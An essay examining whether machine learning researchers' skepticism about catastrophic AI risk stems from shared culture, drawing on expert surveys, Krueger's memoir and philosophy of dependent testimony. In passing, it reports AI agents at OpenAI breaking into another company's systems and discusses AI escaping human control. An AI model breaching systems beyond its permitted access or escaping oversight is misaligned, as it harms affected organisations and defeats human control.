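# Machine learning culture as a shared source of skepticism about catastrophic AI risk

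## The claim and the people it concerns

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced artificial intelligence causes human extinction, a permanent loss of human control, or harm on a similar scale. Many of the people who build AI systems using machine learning, in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules, have doubted that this risk is worth worrying about. Outsiders often treat their doubt as strong evidence because these people know the technology best. Some critics, including a few AI researchers, reply that the doubt owes a good deal to a shared culture: similar training, similar standards of evidence, memories of failed promises, and, for many, salaries from the same industry. If the critics are right, the doubters may have formed far fewer independent judgments than their number suggests.

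The clearest short statement of this view is *Why do some AI researchers dismiss the potential risks to humanity?* (2023), a comment by machine learning researcher David Krueger for New Scientist, which ran in print as *Facing AI extinction*. Krueger writes that he knew the arguments about dangerous AI before 2012 and assumed that researchers had good reasons for not worrying. After ten years in the field, he believes the main reasons are "cultural and historical". By 2012, several waves of hype had come to nothing, and most AI researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they did replicate human intelligence and worked on narrower problems, such as autonomous driving. When people outside the field raised the question again, researchers were quick to call them ignorant and their worries science fiction, though in Krueger's experience the researchers often did not know the arguments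 either. The worry was also easy to dismiss because no safe experiment could show for certain whether an AI system would kill everyone.

The arguments Krueger has in mind are not technical. Human beings outcompeted other species by being cleverer and drove many of them extinct, and AI systems might do the same to human beings. Krueger thinks it doesn't help much that people start out in charge, because many of them would deploy a system with a 99 per cent chance of making them phenomenally rich and a 1 per cent chance of escaping their control and killing everyone. He complains that many researchers had never considered these arguments, though they might have found them weak if they had.

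Krueger has since told the story at greater length in *Diary of a doomer: 12 years arguing about AI risk*, part 1. He recalls arriving at the University of Montreal in 2013 to study deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses many-layered neural networks. He expected to find that the experts had good reasons for their calm, looked forward to AI replacing humanity, or hadn't thought about the risk. He found that mostly they hadn't thought about it. He repeated this to Canadian members of parliament in February 2026, according to the *Evidence* of the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics, and added that the subject was taboo for most of his time in the field.

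If Krueger's recollection is accurate, some of the apparent agreement was only silence from people who had not considered the question, and that silence shouldn't be counted as skepticism about the risk. But he was a party to the dispute, and he is recalling mostly one laboratory. His account also contains some contrary evidence, since at least one leading laboratory did argue about the risk once a popular book prompted it to. After the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* (2014), which argued that machines much cleverer than people could wipe them out, Krueger's supervisor Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, sent the group a radio interview in which he played down such fears. Krueger objected, and the thread ran to 66 replies, 11 of them from Bengio.

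### The claim in three steps

Set out as an argument, the claim runs as follows.

1. Practitioners largely agree in their skepticism about catastrophic AI risk.
2. Common causes, acting on many practitioners at once, produced much of that agreement.
3. Therefore the agreement should count for less, as evidence that the risk is small, than the number of people who share it would suggest.

Each step can fail separately. Whether practitioners agree is an empirical question, and the answer may have changed since Krueger wrote. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports a large survey of AI researchers from the end of 2024 in which the median respondent put the chance of extinction or a comparably severe loss of human power at 10 per cent, so the profession is hardly united in dismissing the risk.

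Even if practitioners do agree, common causes may not explain their agreement. Each might have examined the arguments independently, with long experience of how AI systems behave, and found them unconvincing. In that case, the number of practitioners who agree is roughly as strong a piece of evidence as it appears to be.

The inference to the conclusion is harder to assess, because the conclusion has a modest reading and a strong one. Chemists agree that heating lead will not turn it into gold, and most of them learned the reasons from much the same textbooks. Polling a thousand chemists therefore tells us little more than polling ten. On the modest reading this is all the claim amounts to: after a while, further heads add very little. Yet nobody concludes that the chemists' agreement is poor evidence, since the textbooks are good. To reach the strong reading, on which practitioners' agreement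 tells us little about the risk at all, one needs a further premise:

(P) The common causes would have produced much the same skepticism even if the risk were large.

The first two steps don't establish (P), and it is easy to overlook. Krueger himself once gave a reason to doubt it. In an earlier post, *A list of good heuristics that the case for AI x-risk fails*, he granted that researchers might be right, on some level, to give the subject no time. Everyone needs rules of thumb for deciding which alarming ideas to examine, and the case for an AI takeover fails many that he called "powerful and accurate". One is that prophets of technological doom have usually been wrong. A rule like that is a common cause of skepticism across the profession, and it is also fairly sensible.

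A shared source is anything that shapes many people's judgments at once, whether or not they influence one another. Krueger's memoir gives an example from machine learning. As a student in 2009, he heard a five-minute lecture on neural networks that ended with the conventional wisdom that they don't work. Researchers who had never met would have absorbed the same mistaken verdict. An experiment corrected it within three years, when a neural network called AlexNet won the leading image recognition competition in 2012. Krueger's point about safe experiments implies that we can't settle whether an AI system will kill everyone in the same way.

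### What the skeptics hold, and who they are

Risk skepticism covers two views that writers on both sides tend to conflate. The first is that the chance of catastrophe is negligible. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a Noema essay by a group of AI researchers, calls extinction by a rogue AI an extremely unlikely scenario that rests on dubious assumptions. The second is that the chance is real but too small or too distant to deserve attention now. Andrew Ng, a prominent machine learning researcher, likened the worry to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Krueger writes in part 2 of *Diary of a doomer* that Bengio moved fairly quickly from calling the concern nonsense to calling it valid but less pressing than other problems. That was a change from the first view to the second, but a newspaper could have called him a skeptic throughout.

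Polls that rank researchers' worries do not show how likely those researchers think extinction is. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes that they are not, because extinction did not reach researchers' top ten concerns and only 3 per cent named it as their greatest worry. But a person may think extinction quite possible and still worry more about something nearer at hand.

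Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, defines the groups differently. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), he describes skeptics as people who dismiss or cast doubt on the scientific consensus of the AI safety community, and reserves "deniers" for those who reject any concern, even about systems already in use. He compares deniers to people who deny climate change. Defining skeptics this way settles in advance who is right. If they are by definition at odds with a scientific consensus, their agreement with one another will seem to need a cultural explanation. The two views above don't assume that either side is right, and either view might be correct.

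A practitioner here is a person who does machine learning research or engineering in a university or a company. No register of practitioners exists, so studies of their views usually sample conference authors. The organisers of the 2024 survey wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. They received 2,052 replies, about 10 per cent, and analysed 1,580 of them. Portfolio adds the organisers' caution that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underweighted, because those companies publish less and less at these venues. Engineers who build systems but never write papers would not appear in such a sample.

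This matters because the parts of the profession don't seem to think alike. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers from universities and frontier companies in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The academics were more skeptical than the company researchers that progress would become explosive. Twenty-five interviews cannot establish proportions, and Krueger is again an interested party, but if salaries alone explained researchers' views, one would expect the company researchers to be the calmer group. Some company staff are alarmed. Evan Hubinger, who works at the AI company Anthropic on making AI systems fit human values, publicly put the chance of human extinction from AI within a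 decade above 10 per cent, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

The field has older divisions too. Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, began speaking publicly about loss of control in 2013. Krueger recalls that people in his part of the field wrote Russell off as a "good old-fashioned AI" man, meaning someone from the tradition that came before machine learning. If that is typical, "AI researchers" and "machine learning practitioners" are different populations with different ideas of who counts as an insider. Yampolskiy would discount both groups' views on risk, arguing that expertise in building AI is not expertise in its safety, just as someone who knows all about cement may not know where to put the emergency exits. He has a point, but his approach leaves the question to people who chose to study the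 danger, most of whom probably thought it serious beforehand.

### Counting experts in 2016

Yampolskiy lists the claim that most AI researchers are not worried among the standard objections to taking the risk seriously. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher and then head of the Allen Institute for AI, made the best-known attempt to quantify this claim. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, sent an anonymous survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, whom it elects for significant and sustained contributions, usually over ten years or more. The survey, described in AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019), had one question. It quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, roughly an intellect far beyond the best human minds in nearly every field, and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?"

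Eighty fellows (41 per cent) answered. None chose the next ten years, six (7.5 per cent) chose ten to 25 years, 54 (67.5 per cent) chose more than 25 years, and 20 (25 per cent) chose "never". Etzioni published the result in MIT Technology Review that September, with a subtitle to the effect that few of the people who should really know regard AI as a threat to humanity.

Etzioni had asked experts when they expected superintelligence, but not whether they considered it a threat. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Russell made this point in the same magazine, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Etzioni had inferred that the experts saw no threat by treating anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years" in the poll, so Etzioni's method counted one of the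 most worried people in the field among the unworried. Dafoe and Russell added that by the same reasoning we should ignore climate change, and that the same figures would have supported the headline that 75 per cent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable.

They also had their own count, from Bostrom's survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers. More than half of those who responded saw at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level machine intelligence would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad", the latter meaning existential catastrophe. The survey did at least ask about harm, but because this figure combines the two outcomes, we can't tell how many respondents gave at least 15 per cent to catastrophe alone.

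In a conciliatory reply on 2 November 2016, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He maintained that scientists should assess statements about AI risk using data, which his article had offered. He did not defend inferring "no threat" from "more than 25 years".

The poll is therefore almost useless as a measure of risk skepticism, except perhaps for the 20 fellows who said "never". Even if Etzioni had asked the right question and all 80 fellows had answered that there was no threat, their answers might not have been 80 independent pieces of evidence. An anonymous ballot makes it harder for fellows to influence one another, but it cannot remove what they already had in common. Fellowship usually takes a decade of work, so most of them had learned their trade well before the deep learning breakthrough of 2012. An earlier AAAI panel, convened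 by the society's president in 2009, did not use a ballot. It discussed the long-term future of AI and, as Yampolskiy recounts, reported overall skepticism about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control. Because the panel deliberated together and issued one statement, its conclusion is closer to a single judgment than to a separate judgment from each member.

### Russell on denial

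In *Human Compatible* (2019), published three years after the exchange with Etzioni, Russell gave his own explanation of why colleagues were unworried. He adapted one chapter as *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019). With so much at stake, he writes, one would expect the best minds to be weighing the arguments, but instead "a great deal of effort has gone into various forms of denial". In a passage of the book that Yampolskiy quotes, Russell sorts the reactions of technical audiences. Some people deny that the problem is real. Others accept that it is real but say that it can't be solved, that something else is more important, or that it is better left unmentioned. Still others propose an instant fix.

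Some of the book's examples are remarkably bad arguments. One is that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and did not take over the world, so there is no reason to fear superhuman AI. Another is that machines have never killed millions of people, so they never will. According to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020), the book lists such remarks under "Instantly Regrettable Remarks" and attributes them to well-known but unnamed AI researchers.

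Russell comes closest to Krueger's claim when he discusses a report by AI100, a long-running study of AI's future. The report stated that superhuman robots were not on the horizon and probably not even possible. Russell found this astonishing from a field whose long-term aim is human-level or superhuman machines. He compared it to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would be no cure. Since the report gave no argument, he looked for a motive and suspected "tribalism", an instinct to unite against what looked like attacks on AI.

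"Suspected" is the right word, because Russell infers a cause outside the arguments from how bad the arguments are, and that inference is only as good as his sample. He drew the sample from dozens of remarks he had read or heard at conferences, and such collections usually leave out the sensible remarks. Several of the opponents he names, among them the psychologist Steven Pinker, the magazine editor Kevin Kelly and Mark Zuckerberg, are not practitioners, so the culture of machine learning laboratories does not explain their views. But his list also includes prominent practitioners such as Ng, Etzioni and Yann LeCun, then director of AI research at Facebook.

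Russell and Krueger also differ about the cause of the skepticism, and evidence could bear on this disagreement. If practitioners were skeptical because they had never met the arguments, hearing them should have changed many minds, whereas more argument from outside should have hardened their skepticism if they were defending their field against outsiders. Krueger told the Canadian committee that he had seen more and more researchers become concerned over the years, which he attributed to growing awareness and to AI progress that had exceeded almost everyone's expectations. His account fits ignorance better than tribalism. It also suggests that the skepticism, whatever its origin, responded more to evidence of AI's capabilities than a merely cultural belief should have.

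## What practitioners say about catastrophic risk

The argument from shared culture depends on practitioners being largely agreed in their skepticism. Surveys should show whether they are, but writers often treat answers to three different questions as interchangeable. Some surveys ask how probable a catastrophe is, others how it ranks among a researcher's worries, and others how near general AI is (roughly, a system that can do most intellectual work as well as a person). A researcher could answer "10 per cent", "well below misinformation" and "decades away" without contradicting herself, and a journalist could report any one of these as her opinion on AI risk.

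### How probable a catastrophe is

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has the longest series of survey answers on the probability of catastrophe. It has surveyed researchers at leading AI venues four times since 2016, most recently in the large survey of conference authors from December 2024, whose results it published in September 2026. One question asked for the chance that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to Portfolio, the median answer was 10 per cent and the mean 18.3 per cent. A Czech press account, SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, gives the same figures in round numbers. The mean is higher than the median because a minority gave very high estimates.

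Each respondent saw one of three randomly assigned versions of this question. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, one was general, one asked about extinction or disempowerment through human inability to control AI systems, and one set a limit of 100 years. Portfolio reports that, across all three versions, 51 per cent of 1,489 respondents put the probability at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more.

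The profession as a whole does not consider the chance negligible. 51 per cent of respondents put it at 10 per cent or more, and nobody would call a 10 per cent chance of a plane crash negligible. The other 49 per cent gave lower figures, but they include people who answered 5 per cent as well as people who answered 0. Only those who answered 0 or very close to it consider the chance negligible, and we can't tell from the median how many did.

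The median on the general question rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 10 per cent a year later, but researchers' views may have changed much less than that suggests. People asked for a percentage tend to pick round numbers, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 when only a few people change their answers. If a couple of dozen of the 1,489 respondents had written 5 instead of 10, the median for the pooled answers would have fallen below 10. One of the three versions of the question already had a median of 10 per cent in the 2023 round, for which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported 2,778 responses.

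The older rounds matter more for the argument from shared culture. In 2016, the year of Etzioni's poll, AI Impacts asked researchers who had published at two machine learning conferences how likely "extremely bad outcomes (e.g. human extinction)" were, and the median answer was already 5 per cent. The median for questions of this kind has been at least that high in every round since. If those respondents were typical, the profession was not united in dismissing the risk even when Krueger found almost nobody in his laboratory who had thought about it. The two observations are compatible, since a researcher might give a 5 per cent estimate in a survey without ever discussing the subject with colleagues.

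AI Impacts acknowledges that it can't say how much of the probability in these estimates belongs to literal extinction and how much to other outcomes of similar severity. Some write-in comments suggest that the share for extinction is low. This ambiguity matters little here, because catastrophic AI risk includes permanent loss of human control, but it makes "researchers see a 10 per cent chance of extinction" a misquotation.

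A more serious worry is that respondents who answer "5 per cent" may not mean it literally. In an experiment discussed by AI Impacts, Karger and colleagues (2023) gave one group of respondents examples of improbable events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". This group's estimates of the chance of extinction were nearly a million times lower. A reduction of that size would turn 5 per cent into about one in 20 million, a negligible chance.

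AI Impacts replies that the effect has appeared only once, as far as it knows, and that someone who thinks the chance is one in a million but feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1. It also asks what the many answers of 10 or 50 per cent could mean if 5 per cent meant almost nothing. These are good replies, but they don't show that the percentage format is neutral. Asking for a number from 0 to 100 leaves little room for small probabilities, whereas listing freak accidents encourages them. AI Impacts adds that respondents who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or somewhat higher numbers, so reflection doesn't seem to lower estimates. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because people who find a danger plausible are more likely to keep thinking about it. The safest reading is that many researchers don't rule out a catastrophe, but that the particular number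 is unreliable.

Surveys differ in what they count as "catastrophic" risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their judgments in between. The 272 experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if business continues as usual. The examples of a catastrophic outcome were more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars in losses, so a year of very costly computer crime might qualify. Someone could therefore accept all 18 judgments and still think human extinction by AI absurd.

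### Where it ranks

In a survey of more than 4,000 researchers, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London included an open question about respondents' greatest worry. About 3 per cent named existential risk, and about 4 per cent named alignment and control, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend and stopping them when they don't. RAI UK based its reassuring conclusion on this survey.

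The share of researchers who name extinction as their greatest worry can be 3 per cent even if the median estimate of its probability is 10 per cent. Suppose a researcher puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent, at some unknown date, and is certain that fake videos will mislead voters this year. She may well name the fake videos as her greatest worry. If every researcher gave the same answers, the median estimate would be 10 per cent and no one would name extinction as their greatest worry.

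The 2024 AI Impacts respondents seem to think somewhat like this. They rated how concerning various scenarios would be over the next 30 years, and Portfolio gives the share who found each one substantially or extremely concerning. The figure was 83 per cent for the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, and 77 per cent for large-scale manipulation of public opinion. It was between 69 and 72 per cent for dangerous groups getting hold of powerful tools such as engineered viruses, authoritarian control of populations, and growing inequality. It was 46 per cent for powerful AI with badly set goals and 43 per cent for AI that causes a catastrophe. So the same sample whose median estimate was 10 per cent was less often concerned about the catastrophic scenarios than about the more familiar ones. If AI Impacts had asked only for the greatest worry, the results might have shown almost no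 sign of a concern that more than two-fifths of respondents hold.

AI Impacts has criticised the UCL survey for a response rate of 4 per cent, what it considers an opaque method of choosing whom to invite, and the apparent exclusion of a fifth of completed questionnaires. It is defending its own survey against a larger rival, so its comparison calls for some caution. The criticism hardly affects the ranking, since AI Impacts' own respondents produced much the same order. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), a survey of practitioners and the public, also found inaccurate information among the most pressing concerns.

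The same survey found that only 33 per cent of practitioners took a favourable view of AI's long-term impact. The Pew Research Center had reported in 2025 that 56 per cent of the experts it surveyed did. Neither figure measures skepticism about catastrophe, because a person can expect AI to do good on the whole and still see a real chance of disaster.

A risk can rank low and still deserve attention, so the rankings don't establish the other kind of risk skepticism, the view that the chance is too small or too distant to deserve attention now, though they might support it. In the 2024 round, 72 per cent of respondents wanted more or much more research on AI safety. Asked what global pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34 per cent chose a faster pace, 29 per cent the current one and 34 per cent a slower one. "AI safety" covers much besides extinction,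 so the 72 per cent can't all be counted as believing in catastrophic risk, but the answers suggest that respondents don't generally think the field's dangers can wait.

### How near general AI is

In 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, whose fellows Etzioni had polled, published a report on the future of AI research. In its survey of 475 people, 76 per cent thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce general intelligence. The result sounds reassuring, and the respondents seem to be the people best placed to judge.

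But the question was about a method, so a respondent could doubt that larger versions of today's systems will lead to general AI and still expect a new idea to produce it within ten years. She could also think general AI is far off but will be very dangerous when it comes, which was roughly Russell's view when he answered "more than 25 years" in 2016. Some routes to mass death, such as engineered viruses, may not need general AI.

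If general AI is a century away, working on its dangers today may be a poor use of time. But the 76 per cent figure supports waiting only if the respondents also doubt the other routes to general AI. The 2024 AI Impacts respondents gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead when machines could take over every occupation, the corresponding date was 2098. Portfolio reports that the organisers do not know why the gap is so wide. Practitioners can therefore sound calm or alarmed about timing, depending on which question is cited.

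In a small online poll of 103 researchers, run by the news site Cybernews from 1 to 9 October 2026, some respondents doubted current methods but still worried about the risk from AI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 52.4 per cent thought general AI would need a fundamental breakthrough. Asked whether self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 30.4 per cent found this very plausible, 33.3 per cent somewhat plausible and only 7.8 per cent not at all plausible. At least about 16 of the 103 must therefore have thought a breakthrough was needed and also found the risk very or somewhat plausible.

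The poll can't support a much stronger conclusion than that. Its eligible respondents included contributors to preprints, which need not have passed review. Even a truly random sample of this size would have a margin of error of up to about ten percentage points, and "a major risk to humanity" may mean something well short of extinction. The poll also followed a summer in which AI agents at OpenAI had broken into another company's systems and the heads of leading AI companies had called for a slower pace, so researchers may have been unusually anxious when they answered. The AI Impacts answers date from well before those events.

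### Who answers, and who does not

About nine in ten of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2024 did not reply. If they differ from those who did, the 10 per cent median could be badly wrong. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a post about the previous round, suspected that many AI researchers aren't very concerned about the risks, so they may never have opened the survey, and that they would have answered differently.

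Thomas Dietterich, a prominent machine learning researcher, refused to answer a survey on AI risk, objecting in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that it focused on how much we should worry when it should have focused on careful risk analysis and policy. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it. He complained that the survey "emphasizes baseless speculation about human extinction" without naming a mechanism, and that such talk draws attention away from urgent existing problems. The survey data include van Erven's answers but not Dietterich's, although the two raised similar objections.

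Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, has calculated how non-response of this kind could halve the share of worried researchers. The same reasoning can be applied to the 2024 figures. Call a researcher worried if she gives at least 10 per cent, and suppose that worried researchers are *k* times as likely to respond as the others. The odds of being worried among respondents are then *k* times the odds in the whole population:

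observed odds = *k* × true odds

The observed share of 51 per cent means odds of about 1.04. If worried researchers were twice as likely as others to reply (*k* = 2), the true odds are 0.52 and the true share is 34 per cent. If they were three times as likely (*k* = 3), the true share is 26 per cent, about half the observed share. With an overall response rate of 10 per cent, a *k* of 3 would mean that about 20 per cent of worried researchers replied and fewer than 7 per cent of the rest.

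AI Impacts thinks a threefold difference is implausible, and most of its reasons concern what people knew when they decided whether to reply. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 15 per cent of those who opened the questions left without answering any, but extinction did not come up until the third page. Of those who answered at least one question, 95 per cent reached the final page. If the subject had been driving unconcerned researchers away, more of them would probably have left when they reached it.

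The best evidence that AI safety enthusiasts did not produce the 2023 median by answering in large numbers comes from respondents who had barely considered the subject. AI Impacts asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of machines smarter than humans, and only 10.3 per cent said that it had been a particular interest of theirs. Among those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little", the median estimate for the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5 per cent, the same as for the whole sample.

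This reply defends the survey as a sample of the profession, but it relies on respondents who say they can hardly remember thinking about the question. When such a person answers "5 per cent", they may mean little more than "probably not, but I don't know". Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) likewise found that many AI experts had limited exposure to the core concepts of AI safety. The survey may therefore reflect what researchers would say if asked without being much evidence that they are right.

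The reply also doesn't answer Dietterich, because removing the enthusiasts corrects for people who took part because they were worried, but not for people who declined because they thought the questions were bad. AI Impacts knows of a few people who declined for that reason. A tiny informal poll suggested that they might make up about 10 per cent of non-respondents, which AI Impacts considers unlikely. In 2024 it gave non-respondents a link to explain why they hadn't taken part. Twelve did, and two of them mentioned wanting to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as advocacy for slowing AI down. Twelve people out of many thousands are too few to show how common that motive is. AI Impacts also argues mainly from the 2023 round, in which 15 per cent replied. Its case is weaker for 2024, when fewer people replied and more of those invited may have heard of the survey.

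Some biases probably push the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. In 2023, researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia were 84 per cent as likely as average to reply, and among those who did, median estimates for extinction or disempowerment were higher. Women replied at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they were only about a tenth of the population surveyed, so this can't have changed the totals much.

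The sample probably underweights staff of the leading AI companies, and this is the gap that matters most for the argument from shared culture. These staff share an employer's interest most directly, and the best-known evidence about them comes from people who chose to speak. Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation, has published interviews with 12 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania reports that Geoffrey Irving, who worked at the first two, puts the chance of human extinction at about a half, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10 per cent or more, a figure he himself finds absurdly high. Palisade says its sample is unrepresentative because it recruited through its own contacts, mostly people with something to say agreed, and members of safety teams are over-represented. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026,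 told the public that "the people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all", according to the L.A. Times. The interviews show that some of them do, but not how many of their colleagues agree.

### Who can still be called skeptical

Even if worried researchers were three times as likely to reply, about a quarter of the profession would still put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more, so there is no consensus that the chance is negligible. Some eminent people do hold that view, but among published researchers they appear to be a minority, and nobody has measured its size well. Any explanation of why they agree also has to explain why so many of their colleagues, who had the same training and went to the same conferences, do not share their view.

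The milder view, that the risk does not deserve attention now, probably has more support. In the 2024 round, 57 per cent of respondents did not rate AI that causes a catastrophe as a substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years. This is the closest these surveys come to a skeptical majority, but the majority is slim and may include people who were somewhat concerned but had many other worries.

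Another group declines to estimate the risk at all. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk that AI would cause extinction, or a comparable loss of human control, before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers in Gothenburg put it between 60 and 80 per cent, others called it low and the evidence very weak, and others said that far too little is known to give any estimate. Those in the last group are not skeptics in either sense, since declining to estimate a risk does not imply that it is small. A survey that requires a percentage will either force them to give one or leave them out, and a newspaper report may easily count them among the unworried because they call the whole subject speculative.

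## How a shared source lowers the worth of agreement

Many practitioners doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe, though fewer than outsiders often suppose. Someone who can't assess the arguments herself may grow a little more confident that the risk is small with every skeptic she counts. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gave two examples of how this can go wrong. If a guru has a thousand followers who believe whatever he believes, their agreement gives a novice no more evidence than the guru's opinion alone. And a rumour is no more credible when a fourth person repeats it, if all four passed it on without checking.

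Machine learning researchers work in many countries, most of them have never met, and criticising one another's work is part of their job, so they are not much like a guru's followers. If copying were the only way one opinion could depend on another, the argument from shared culture would have little support.

### Agreement that anyone could have predicted

In *Belief Dependence* (2019), Zach Barnett argues that opinions can be dependent even if nobody has copied anybody. In his opening example, a student who can't solve a logic problem on an exam peeks at the answers of three classmates, all about equally good at logic. Anna has answered "not-p", while Beth and Chad have answered "p". The two-to-one majority gives the student a reason to write "p", unless the student saw Chad copy from Beth, in which case the split is effectively one against one.

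Beth's answer caused Chad's, but Barnett uses another case to show that causation isn't essential to discounting an answer like Chad's. Dawn knows a rule for telling a chicken's sex from its head movements. Millions of other people know a different rule, based on the chicken's strut. Each rule is right 90 per cent of the time, and nobody ever misapplies either. The millions need never have met, and each may have discovered the rule alone. When a chicken walks by, Dawn judges it female and everyone else judges it male.

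The bystander should be only 50 per cent confident that the chicken is male, although she would be almost certain of it if she just counted the people on each side. One of the two rules must have failed on this chicken, and since they are equally reliable, she has no reason to suspect one more than the other. Without Dawn's judgment, she should be 90 per cent confident, the same as after hearing from a single user of the strut rule.

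According to Barnett, the millions count as one because an informed bystander could have predicted that they would agree. One person's belief depends completely on another's if, in advance, it is rational to be certain that he would reach his belief given that she reached hers. The two beliefs together are then only as good as hers alone. Copying and using the same method can both make agreement predictable.

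Without the words "in advance", any agreement we already knew about would count as dependent. The words also make dependence relative to what the evaluator knows. An outsider who doesn't know how machine learning researchers learn their trade can reasonably take their agreement at face value. If she later finds out that they all applied the same rule, she should discount the agreement as much as if she had known from the start.

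Barnett adds that dependence is, strictly speaking, a property of opinions rather than of the people who hold them. In his example, Chad copies Beth's answer whenever she has noted that she is very sure of it, and otherwise works through the problem himself. Only his copied answers are worthless to someone who knows Beth's. A researcher might likewise work out for herself how fast her field is moving, but pick up from colleagues the view that talk of extinction is silly. Showing that she formed the first opinion independently would not show that she formed the second that way.

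Thomas Mulligan, in *The Epistemology of Disagreement*, reaches a similar result with numbers. Three equally successful gamblers each report 80 per cent confidence that a horse called Judy's Lightning will win. Two of them judge horses by how they look on the morning of the race, and the third uses a mathematical system. If one of the two who judge by appearance hears from the other, she has learned nothing, because she expected to hear just that. Hearing from the mathematician should make her more confident, although he reports the same figure as she does. Mulligan recommends a rule that, for one informant, comes to this:

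new confidence = old confidence + λ × (reported confidence − expected confidence)

Here λ stands for how much independent insight the informant has. If she expected the mathematician to report 40 per cent and sets λ at 0.3, her confidence rises from 80 to 92 per cent. Mulligan stipulates these inputs and doesn't claim that anyone could derive them from the facts, but he thinks some dependence is nearly universal. For example, two philosophers who disagree about a law have had much the same training, and two weather forecasters look at the same radar data.

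### Why reliable people agree anyway

Agreement can be predictable and still be good evidence. Suppose Beth and Chad each answer correctly five times in six. They must then agree at least two-thirds of the time, whether or not they are connected, because both are usually right. It would be absurd to discount agreement just for being predictable, since that would make the agreement of good judges the most suspect of all.

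Barnett avoids this by asking what we could predict once we suppose the truth of the matter. Chad's belief about p is completely independent of Beth's if two conditions hold:

1. supposing that p is true, learning that Beth arrived at her belief neither raises nor lowers the probability that Chad will arrive at his;
2. supposing that p is false, learning it makes no difference either.

Beth's answering "p" makes it more likely that p is true, and so more likely that Chad will also answer "p". Once we suppose that p is true, her answer is further evidence about his only if something besides the truth connects them. If nothing else does, statisticians call the two answers conditionally independent.

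When both conditions hold, agreement is strong evidence. The probability that Beth and Chad are both right is 5/6 × 5/6, or 25/36, and the probability that both are wrong is 1/36. So if they agree, the chance that they are right is 25/26, about 96 per cent. If Chad copies everything Beth writes, the chance stays at 5/6, about 83 per cent. If he sometimes copies her, it is in between.

In Barnett's closest case to the machine learning profession, nobody copies or shares a rule, but Beth and Chad have the same teacher, who explains some topics very clearly and others confusingly. The whole class therefore tends to get the same problems right and wrong. If Beth got a problem right, it probably came from a well-taught topic, so Chad probably got it right too. Krueger's five-minute lecture on neural networks evidently taught the topic badly, and everyone who sat through one like it was prone to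 the same mistake. Good teaching also makes the students' answers dependent, though on well-taught topics those answers are mostly right.

Agreement alone does not show that opinions share a source. In their survey of this debate, *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, Alves and Posselt point out that people can hold exactly the same political opinion on completely different evidence. The critics therefore need separate evidence of whatever is supposed to connect practitioners' opinions.

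The kind of connection between sources also matters. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025), in *The problem of dependency*, take the case of two doctors who give the same diagnosis. The doctors may have had similar training or used the same test results, or one may have told the other. Any of these would make them agree more often than independent doctors would, so we can't tell from the agreement alone which one explains it. Yet each can require a different correction.

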